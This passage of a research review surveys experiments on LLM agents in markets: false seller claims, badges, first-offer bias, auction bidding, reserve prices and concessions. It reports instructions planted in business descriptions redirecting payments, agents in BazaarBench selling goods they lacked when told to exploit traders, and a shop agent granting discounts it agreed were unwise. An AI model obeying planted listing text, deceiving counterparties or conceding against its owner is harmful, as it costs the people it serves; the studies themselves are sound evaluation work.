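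None of these claims had much effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, typically sending the dishonest business less than one of the three payments. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b paid manipulators more, and false credentials and invented popularity worked particularly well on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Instructions planted in a description often led these three models to send the manipulator every payment, and also had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

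Since the honest description served as a control, the extra payments must have come from the false text. This comparison is therefore better evidence of credulity than any single trick in the shops. The scores apply only to the 2025 models tested, but some newer models have similar weaknesses. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) measured how accurately models recommended options before and after persuasive details were added. A prestigious affiliation cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5%, the largest drop for that kind of detail. In one set of tests, a line about 50,000 units sold cut every model's accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5%.

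In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) set an invented brand against a well-known one with identical specifications and added sales copy to the invented brand. Claims of authority or popularity displaced the known brand 50 to 73% of the time, while anchoring, scarcity and appeals to loss did so only 9.6 to 12.9% of the time. Appeals to loss were among the least persuasive tactics, whereas one would expect them to be among the most persuasive if caution were these agents' main weakness.

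### What a claim is worth in money

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how strongly a claim sways a model by the price increase needed to offset it. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Counting choices alone can hide differences in strength, because two claims look equal if the model always chooses the product that carries them. They also swapped the order of the products and which one carried the sentence, so that neither could affect the result.

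The table shows how large a percentage price increase each sentence could offset for headphones. All three models almost never paid 10% more for one of two identical products.

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
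| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 |

Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the agents are susceptible to particular claims rather than generally gullible. They warn against ranking models by these figures, because a model that is more sensitive to price will show a smaller premium for the same claim.

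A 12.9% premium, about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, may not be too high, since popularity can be a sign of quality. But a seller gains from calling its product a best-seller even when it isn't one. If an agent thought half of such claims were false, paying $17 more would make sense only if it valued a real best-seller about $34 more than an ordinary product, which is over a quarter of the price. That seems high for two products with the same rating and specifications.

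The agents seem to understand what a claim means and then believe it too readily. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 21.6% for a coffee machine when its listing cited the approval of coffee experts, but only 1.9% when it cited audio experts.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o preferred a product described as one that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" to one that 1 in 10 buyers return, and kept choosing it until it cost 22.3% more. The two descriptions give the same return rate, so neither could have given the agent a false belief about returns. Llama 3.3 70B showed no such preference. For GPT-4o at least, wording alone can influence a choice as much as an expert's recommendation.

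Empty praise has a similar effect. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested phrases like "world-class" in the descriptions of tools that an agent can call, such as a weather service. Heavy praise raised a tool's selection rate by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a specification the agent could verify. A warning in the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five. If credulity were the only fault, the warning would probably have changed more of them.

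### Badges, rankings and rewritten listings

Agents do distinguish between sources to some extent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied prices and ratings, and attached badges at random, so any effect of a badge could not reflect a better product. A product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time fared as follows:

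| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents counted advertising against a product and gave great weight to the platform's endorsement. Both responses are reasonable in direction, since an advertiser has an obvious motive and a platform may have a reputation to protect. Whether the agents gave the endorsement too much weight depends on how the platform awards it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an Overall Pick badge offset a price increase of 138%, which would be justified only if the badge were very informative. A low-stock tag had either no clear effect or a negative one.

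Sellers can also gain without making false claims. Allouah and colleagues told a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without making up features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the best added 23.6 points.

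Some of the agents' mistakes involved no persuasion. When one product was slightly cheaper but otherwise identical to the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%. The agents made fewer of these errors when the differences were larger, so a seller with a small advantage can't count on winning the sale.

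### When every seller exaggerates

In the experiments described so far, one seller made a special claim while its rivals stayed neutral. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let all the sellers compete and used newer models as buyers. Ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram each had a seller agent, whose only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw a description of up to 300 characters for each tool and picked one tool to answer a question. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

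With each of the five models tested, sellers began to claim more than their tools delivered. With four, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers succeeded as often as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until their descriptions looked alike, and buyers then chose by position in the list. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram, where it would have succeeded 35% of the time.

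A more suspicious buyer would probably have done no better, because the loss came from sellers making their claims useless to buyers. Like the rice seller's claim about costs, a claim that every seller makes gives a buyer no information, and the buyers had nothing else to go on. Tang and colleagues withheld reputations and usage figures and started a new session for each question, so a buyer couldn't learn from a bad choice. Under those rules, picking the first tool on the list was as good as any other guess.

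*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where agents could be harmed by other agents' lies. A hundred agents traded second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, in three markets that ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Five models then took turns controlling 20 of the agents for another week. When these 20 agents sold goods under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals they agreed to went through even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. When they were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and it reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers never had.

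A deal went through only when the buyer also confirmed it, so the buying agents were approving purchases that had gone wrong. Some of these approvals were unavoidable because the market had no inspection step for goods sent by post. But Wang and colleagues also recorded agents confirming deals too early, for example before the scheduled delivery, which is harder to excuse. A buyer that does this gives up a free check on whether the goods arrive. The credulous agent in the shop example would not pay for a check either, but an agent that simply does what the seller asks would also confirm early.

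### The first workable offer

In the Magentic market, the order in which proposals arrived affected the agents' choices more than anything a business wrote about itself. The agents usually chose the first proposal and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

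Sonnet 4.5 is the most informative case because it was also the model least affected by false claims. An agent can evidently be hard to deceive and still buy from whoever answers first. A business selling to Sonnet 4.5 would do better to reply quickly than to lie.

Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a later offer would have been better. If three proposals are the same, as the businesses were in a separate test of search order, accepting the first saves time and the customer loses nothing.

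The agents made worse purchases when they had more options. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut consumer welfare by 65.4% for Sonnet 4, by 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 4.3% for GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so the early proposals, which the agents tend to accept, are more likely to be poor.

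The preference for first proposals can be only part of the explanation. GPT-4o was among the models that favored them most, yet its welfare fell least. Most models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did not do better as a result. The larger losses may therefore depend as much on which businesses an agent contacts as on when it stops.

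### Trust, fear or a failure to compare

An agent might take the first offer because it trusts the seller, because it is avoiding the risk of losing the deal, or because it never compares offers that arrive one at a time. A modified version of the market could distinguish these causes.

Suppose a meal is worth $20 to the customer. The first restaurant offers it for $11, a gain of 9, and adds that nobody nearby is cheaper. From the average price it was given, the agent can expect a second restaurant to offer $9, a gain of 11. Let r be the chance that both deals fall through while the agent waits, leaving the customer with nothing. Waiting is then worth

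11(1 − r),

which is more than 9 as long as r is below 2/11, or about 0.18. An agent that puts r at 0.1 values waiting at 9.9, so it waits.

An agent could take the $11 offer for three different reasons. It may judge by the worst case and, because it can't rule out an r of 0.3, value waiting at 7.7. It may believe the seller's claim and so expect no better price. Or it may pay for the first proposal that meets its needs, without any calculation. Three changes to the experiment would distinguish these reasons.

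| Why the agent takes the $11 offer | The seller drops its claim | The seller holds the offer open | Both offers arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes nobody is cheaper | Waits for $9 | Takes $11 | Takes $9 |
| It fears ending up with nothing | Takes $11 | Waits for $9 | Takes $9 |
| It doesn't compare offers over time | Takes $11 | Takes $11 | Takes $9 |
| It picks whatever is first | Takes $11 | Takes $11 | Takes the one listed first |

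Existing results cover part of this table. The best evidence on offers that arrive together is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which had 28 models choose between real New York hotels shown side by side, then repeated every choice with the hotels in a different order. Five small or older models picked the first-listed hotel in 88 to 100% of cases. The other 23 did not consistently favor one position, and nearly all of them responded to price. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to price and booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, compared with $393 for Phi-4 Mini on the same tasks. Most capable models can therefore compare offers when they see them together.

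Order still has some influence on models that compare options. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. In the Magentic market, where the search results held only three identical restaurants, order had almost no such effect on GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models still heavily favoured the first proposal they received, which suggests that the problem is their failure to wait for other offers rather than how they read them.

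Fear of losing the deal looks like a weaker explanation. Claims that stock is running out had little or no effect on the shopping agents, although an agent may treat a line in a listing differently from a live offer. Businesses in the Magentic market also couldn't withdraw a proposal, so an agent risked little by waiting, though it may not have realised this. The most direct test would be to tell agents that an offer will stay open, but nobody seems to have done this.

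Collecting several offers does not guarantee a good choice either. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 acted as a seller that could approach several buyers. With high reasoning effort, it contacted 3.8 buyers on average but sold to the richest one only 46.5% of the time. With reasoning switched off, it contacted 1.1 buyers on average and sold to the richest one 69.1% of the time. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer in 63.7% of cases, so choosing the highest opening offer would have found that buyer more often than the high-effort search did. Because this newer model was selling, the result does not show whether current buying agents would still take the first proposal.

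### Budgets that weaken bargaining

Agents can also settle too soon with a single seller. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer was told to get the lowest price it could and not to exceed its budget.

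One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. The researchers used five budgets for each product, from 20% above retail ($32,394 for the Camry) to 20% below wholesale ($17,277). At the lowest budget, the only correct outcome is no deal, because any price would be above the buyer's budget or below the seller's wholesale cost.

Some agents made a deal anyway. Across all budgets, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its limit as a buyer in 11.8% of negotiations and sold below cost in 7.9%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.3% and 5.8%. Most of the stronger models did much better. For example, o3 went over budget in 2.7% of negotiations and sold below cost in 0.5%. The agents' instructions stated these limits, so they could break them without believing anything false. Even o4-mini occasionally sold below cost when the buyer had too little money,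 though it never did at the other budgets. This looks more like accommodating a buyer who can't pay than being too ready to believe one.

Weaker models also got worse prices within their limits. Against DeepSeek-R1, weak buyers paid about 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with itself. Weak sellers did worse than weak buyers, and GPT-3.5 accepted prices 14.1% lower.

Some buyers agreed to pay more than the retail price, mostly when they had a large budget. These deals typically began with the seller asking what the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price near that figure, and the buyer accepted. The buyer knew the retail price throughout, so the seller had not misled it about that. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not make this mistake.

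Large budgets led to worse deals even when the buyer paid less than retail. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with more to spend tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget, while buyers with less bargained harder. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results, which would be about $2,400 on the Camry. A higher budget doesn't change the car's value or the seller's cost. The agents seem to have judged offers by whether they fit the budget, much as the Magentic agents paid for the first acceptable proposal.

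## The case for caution: low bids, quick concessions and dislike of unknown odds

An agent that accepts the first price within its budget may simply be hedging. On this view, agents have sound beliefs but pay too much for safety. A counterparty could profit from that without lying, by offering certainty and charging for it.

Models seem cautious in several settings. When offered Ellsberg's urns, they nearly always choose the urn with known odds. In some auctions they bid less than an item is worth to them, and in bargaining games they propose trades that the other side readily accepts but that earn the models little.

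### Urns with unknown odds

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models a version of Ellsberg's choice. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing red paid the same prize from either urn. The researchers varied the prize and listed the urns in random order. They tested two sizes of Qwen3, as well as Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 models. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order in which the urns were listed, which made it seem neutral.

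Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) used Ellsberg's original urns in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, offering $20 for drawing red, then $20 for drawing black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and every answer showed the ambiguity-averse pattern. Bini and colleagues call this human-like because most people choose the same way, but the people Dembo and colleagues studied were far from unanimous.

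A counterparty could profit from a preference this strong. Suppose an agent holds a bet that pays $30 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. If it judges by the worst case and thinks the share of red balls could be as low as 30%, it values the bet at $9. Someone could buy the bet for $10 and, if red and black are equally likely, collect $15 on average. The same trade would work on every agent that reasons this way. Negotiators rarely know the odds that a seller will go lower or that a customer will walk away, so agents could lose money if they show the same caution in negotiations.

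### Does a famous puzzle measure a disposition?

The near-unanimous answers are weak evidence of strong caution. Unless an agent has some reason to think one colour is more common, the two urns offer the same expected value, and neither prompt allowed indifference as an answer. An agent that maximises expected value would have to break the tie. If it had even a slight preference for the urn with the clearer description, it would choose that urn every time, just as a strongly cautious agent would.

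A better test would make the known urn pay less. Suppose red from the unknown urn still pays $30:

- An expected-value agent that thinks the colours equally likely switches to the unknown urn as soon as the known urn's prize drops to $29.
- An agent that follows Ellsberg's milder rule, with a confidence of 3/4 in its best estimate and a range of 30% to 70% red, switches when the prize falls below $27.
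- A worst-case agent with the same range switches only when the prize falls below $18.

Tak and colleagues varied the prize but kept it equal for both urns, so their results can't distinguish these agents.

Each study helps rule out an explanation that the other leaves open. Bini and colleagues' prompt listed the known urn first both times, so a model that always picked the first option would have looked averse to ambiguity. Tak and colleagues' random ordering rules this out for most of their models. But their sample prompt pays only for red, so a model that assumed red was rarer in the unknown urn would also have avoided that urn. Bini and colleagues' second question, about black, rules out that explanation for the models they tested.

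Even a clear violation of expected utility theory would not prove that an agent compares worst cases. Helzner points out that choices between pairs of options can show that an agent departs from the theory without showing which of the theory's assumptions it breaks. Helzner's experiments included urn gambles but did not test for ambiguity aversion, because the statistical model assumes a single set of probabilities.

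Models may also be repeating an answer they have read, since textbooks have reprinted Ellsberg's puzzle with the usual human response for decades. In one experiment, Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors and added a summary of classic findings about human errors to some of the prompts. The summary made rational answers about 29 percentage points less likely on three other well-known puzzles about risk, apparently because reading about human mistakes led the models to reproduce them. Ellsberg's puzzle was not among the three, but its typical answer is at least as famous.

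The models were also much less cautious when they knew the odds. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was within 15% of that sum. With reasoning on, the model nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. Bini and colleagues offered a coin flip that would win $110 or lose $100. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B made the rational choice and accepted in all 100 runs, although both had always avoided the urn with unknown odds. Claude 3 Opus accepted 34 times and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12 times.

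These results make it hard to argue that models are cautious in general. They may still dislike unknown odds in particular, which would matter more in a market than in a casino. But their attitude to risk is easy to change. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was clearly the better choice.

### Low bids in second-price auctions

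Auctions provide a firmer test because theory specifies the correct bid. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which its last rival dropped out.

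Suppose an item is worth $50 to a bidder in a second-price auction. It has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If the bidder offers b, it wins whenever the rival offers less, and its expected gain is

(50b − b²/2) / 100.

Bidding $50 gives an expected gain of $12.50, and bidding $40 gives $12.00. The gain is smaller at $40 because one time in ten the rival bids between $40 and $50, and the bidder misses an item that would have cost $45 on average. Bidding $60 also gives $12.00, because the bidder sometimes pays more than the item is worth.

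Bidding the full $50 is never worse than bidding $40 and is sometimes better. If the rival bids below $40, both bids win and pay the same price. If the rival bids above $50, both lose. If the rival bids between $40 and $50, only the $50 bid wins, and it makes a profit.

So uncertainty about rivals can't justify a low bid. Even if an agent has no idea how others will bid, bidding $50 is worth at least as much as bidding $40 under every set of probabilities it might consider. The worst-case rule never favours the lower bid either, though it treats the two as equal if one of those sets makes it certain that the rival will bid more than $50. Ordinary dislike of risk can't justify a low bid either, since a bidder who offers exactly what the item is worth can't lose money.

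Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran these auctions with five models and compared the bids with published results on people. In each auction, three bidders used the same model. Each bidder learned its own value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 49, and bid once, with instructions to maximise its expected profit. With three bidders, the theoretical bid in a first-price auction is two thirds of the bidder's value.

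In the table, the average error is the distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures were reconstructed from summary statistics, so small differences between people and models mean little.

| Bidder | Second-price: average error | Share of wrong bids that were too low | First-price: average error | Share of wrong bids that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
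| People | 5.6% | about 8% | 24.8% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% | 27.6% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | about a third | 24.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 100% | 27.1% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 94% | 38.2% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | only one wrong bid | 0.1% | no wrong bids |

In the second-price auction, people who bid the wrong amount usually bid too much. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly did the same, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B usually bid too little. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the theoretically optimal amount.

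A mistake about the rules explains these low bids better than caution does. In a first-price auction, a bidder has to offer less than its value to make any profit, and a model that carried this habit over to a second-price auction would bid too low. The clock auctions support this explanation. In a setting where the bidders' values partly moved together, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with sealed bids and 0.8% with an open clock. A bidder in a clock auction still doesn't know how long its rivals will stay, but its decision is easier because it only has to remain while the price is below its value.

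Changing only the description of the auction also helped. Shah and colleagues kept the sealed second-price rules but told bidders to think of their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of a rising-price auction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then bid closer to their values. Gemini 2.0 Flash had little room to improve and did not. If the models had been hedging against unknown rivals, a new description of the same auction should have made little difference.

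The low bids also cost most of these models very little. In the $50 example, a bid 9% too low, close to GPT-4o's average error, reduces the expected gain by less than 1%. A bid 55% too low, close to the average error of Llama 3 8B, reduces it by about 30%.

### Bidding too much to win

First-price auctions support the caution view better, although the bids there were too high. Raising a first-price bid works like insurance, because the bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. Take the $50 item again, with one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A bid of $25 wins a quarter of the time and earns $25 when it wins, so the expected gain is $6.25, the highest possible. A bid of about $33 wins a third of the time and earns about $17 when it wins, so the expected gain falls to $5.56. A bidder whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its profit,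 a common way to represent dislike of risk, would choose that second bid.

When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash bid wrongly in first-price auctions, they mostly bid too high, as this account predicts. The size of the errors is harder to explain. In a three-bidder auction, risk-neutral bidders would offer two thirds of their value, and bidders with square-root utility would offer 80%. If all of GPT-4o's errors were overbids, its average error would correspond to bids of about 85%. That would imply a strong dislike of risk, but GPT-4, an older model from the same company, accepted the $110 coin flip every time. A simpler possibility is that these models start from their own value and don't reduce it enough.

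The models' errors in common-value auctions look like the opposite of caution. In these auctions, the item, such as an oil field, is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a private estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high, a problem known as the winner's curse.

In Shah and colleagues' version, the item was worth between 20 and 29, and each of the three bidders received an estimate that could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. The highest of the three estimates is 10 too high on average, so if the item is worth 25, the highest estimate will average 35. A bidder that offers close to its estimate will therefore often win at a loss. To avoid this, a bidder has to recognize that if it wins, both rivals probably had lower estimates, and reduce its bid to allow for that.

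All five models showed the winner's curse more strongly in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. GPT-4o's average error was 60% in first-price auctions and 41% in second-price ones, compared with 48% and 18% for people. Even GPT-5-mini, which bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it, missed by 30% and 15%. Most of these figures come from only about 30 bids each, so the exact sizes of the errors are uncertain.

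A cautious bidder should be less prone to this mistake, because it would judge by the worst case, assume the item might be worth little and bid low. The models instead treated a rough estimate as accurate, which looks like overconfidence and is closer to credulity than to caution.

### Sellers that ask too little

A seller in a second-price auction can set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. A high reserve can bring in more money but risks leaving the item unsold, so a cautious seller should set a low one. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared the reserves that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set over 60 rounds with those set by human sellers. Each round had between one and ten bidders, who valued the item at between 0 and 100. The average value was 25 in one kind of market and 75 in the other.

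| Seller | Average reserve | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 33.0 |

The models asked for less than people did. Feng and colleagues then told the models to be either risk-seeking or risk-averse. The risk-seeking instruction raised their reserves, but the risk-averse one barely changed them, so the models were about as cautious by default as when told to be cautious. This is probably the most direct evidence for the caution view, because it compares each model's default behaviour with its behaviour under an instruction to be cautious.

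The lower reserves did not reduce overall profits, and the models earned slightly more than people. When several bidders compete, their bids usually determine the price and the reserve matters little. The item also sells more often when the reserve is low. Some human sellers set extreme reserves and lost sales.

The danger is greatest with a single bidder, because no second bid can push the price up and the buyer simply pays the reserve. GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2 in these rounds. The distributions that Feng and colleagues used imply the following results for a single bidder:

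| Market | Most profitable reserve | Expected revenue at that reserve | Expected revenue at a reserve of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value 25 | 42 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Average value 75 | 63 | 47.2 | 2.0 |

A lone buyer could therefore get an item from GPT-4o for almost nothing, without making any claim. Ordinary caution doesn't explain a reserve this low, because a seller with the square-root attitude to profit would still set a reserve of about 22 in the first market and 52 in the second. The agents' instructions also gave the distributions of bidders' values, so the odds weren't unknown. GPT-4o may have relied on competition to set the price and failed to account for a single bidder having none. With one bidder, the Claude models set reserves near 15, which is also low but close to the reserves people set.

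The models looked cautious when setting a reserve, but a second task in the same study weakens the idea that they are cautious by default. They had to order newspapers before knowing how many they could sell, with demand equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. If a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, the most profitable order on average is 225. A cautious seller would order fewer to avoid paying for unsold copies. With no instruction about risk, the models ordered close to the most profitable quantity, and they ordered less when Feng and colleagues told them to be risk-averse.

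### Offers made to be accepted

The main risk in a negotiation is ending up with no deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people, language models and a purpose-built program handle that risk. Three players traded chips, each starting with ten of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could therefore profit by selling them to one who valued them at 90 cents.

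Players took turns proposing a trade, such as four blue chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. Each game had nine turns. The 216 human participants earned real money for their gains, and the researchers repeated the games from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and with Bayesian agents.

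A Bayesian agent here is a program that keeps an explicit probability for every combination of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, giving no extra weight to being liked or avoiding refusal. It assumes that others will accept anything that leaves them better off, and updates its probabilities after each acceptance or refusal.

The table gives the results for games with three colours. The first column shows each group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible.

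| Players | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The Bayesian agents earned the most even though the others often refused their proposals. GPT-4o's groups did about as well as the human groups. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o typically offered many chips for a few and gained little from its own proposals. Language models also tended to commit chips early, which left them unable to make better trades later.

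On the caution view, GPT-4o accepted a lower average payoff to reduce the risk of refusal. Suppose a bold proposal would earn $3 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while a modest one would earn $1 and has a 90% chance. The bold proposal is worth $1.50 on average and the modest one 90 cents. But an agent might be unsure of those chances and think that the bold proposal has anywhere from a 20% to an 80% chance and the modest one from 85% to 95%. At worst, the bold proposal is then worth 60 cents and the modest one 85 cents, so an agent that compares worst cases makes the modest proposal. A counterparty that recognised this could refuse good offers and wait for better ones.

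The experiment did not test that last step, because people played only with people and each kind of agent played only with its own kind. When GPT-4o gave away too many chips, another GPT-4o agent received them, so the generosity did not reduce the group's total. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher counterparties could exploit this habit, but their experiment doesn't measure how much those counterparties would gain.

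Some of the proposals were too generous to be explained by a wish to limit the worst outcome. A player whose offer fails keeps its chips and loses nothing, so it should never propose a trade that leaves it worse off. But in the two-colour games, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accepted proposals lost it an average of 30 cents each. It had been told to propose only trades that gained it money, and that it could avoid trading by asking for more chips than anyone had. Bad arithmetic or an eagerness to please could explain these losses.

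Politeness could also produce the milder concessions. Qian and colleagues suggest three possible causes: training on cooperative conversations, a tendency towards passive and risk-averse responses, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Only the second is caution, and the results can't distinguish it from the other two. An experimenter could separate them by telling the proposer exactly which trades the other players will accept. A cautious agent would then face no risk of rejection and should ask for as much as it can get, whereas a polite agent would probably still give chips away.

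A result from Tak and colleagues comes close to this test because it involves no risk of refusal. They asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell everyday items it owned, such as a mug or an umbrella, and the highest price it would pay for the same items. People usually want more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the model's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. If it traded at those prices, a counterparty could repeatedly sell it an item and buy it back, making an average profit of $2.72 each time.

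Caution doesn't explain the gap, because an agent that judged by the worst case would put a low value on an item of uncertain worth whether it was buying or selling. To check whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, Tak and colleagues described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, but the average selling price was still only $4.13. They suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to quote a fair price even when asked what they would want for themselves.

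## The case for accommodation: agents that give way without being convinced

Anthropic suspects that helpfulness training caused many of its shop's problems. It first speculated in June 2025 that this training had made Claudius too willing to grant requests such as discounts. After the shop's second phase, Anthropic wrote that the models had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

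On this view, an agent can identify a concession as a bad idea and make it anyway. This would explain why Claudius agreed that its discounts made no sense but resumed them within days. It would also fit GPT-4o's tendency to make what Qian and colleagues call "concessionary, acceptance-seeking proposals".

Seymour Cash, the agent that managed Claudius, was supposed to stop it from giving money away. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some of those customers may have deserved leniency, and others may have lied to Claudius. Still, one would expect an approval rate of nearly 90% from a manager that gives way by habit.

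### How training could teach an agent to give way

Developers usually train assistants partly on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models can learn to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, argue that this training gives an agent a reason to concede early even when its reasoning is sound, but they did not test the idea.

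The explanation is plausible because a model that has learned to please whoever writes to it would, as a shop's agent, please the customers rather than the owner. In ordinary chat, the person writing to the model is the person it should help. A shop's agent should help the owner, but the messages it answers come from customers, whose interests conflict with the owner's.

A direct test would have the same model bargain before and after this training, but the nearest evidence is indirect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one from before the training and one from after, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other repeated games. The earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers think the training shifts models towards behaviour people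 approve of, such as fairness, and away from bluffing and retaliation. But a model can predict other people's choices badly and still bargain well for itself.

Training for helpfulness may not be the only kind of training that makes agents concede too much. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model often gave up too much after meeting resistance in a resource-division task, and training it to imitate example negotiations raised the rate of excessive concessions to 29.4%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards results, biased agents towards closing deals.

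### Buying a car with the other side's priorities in hand

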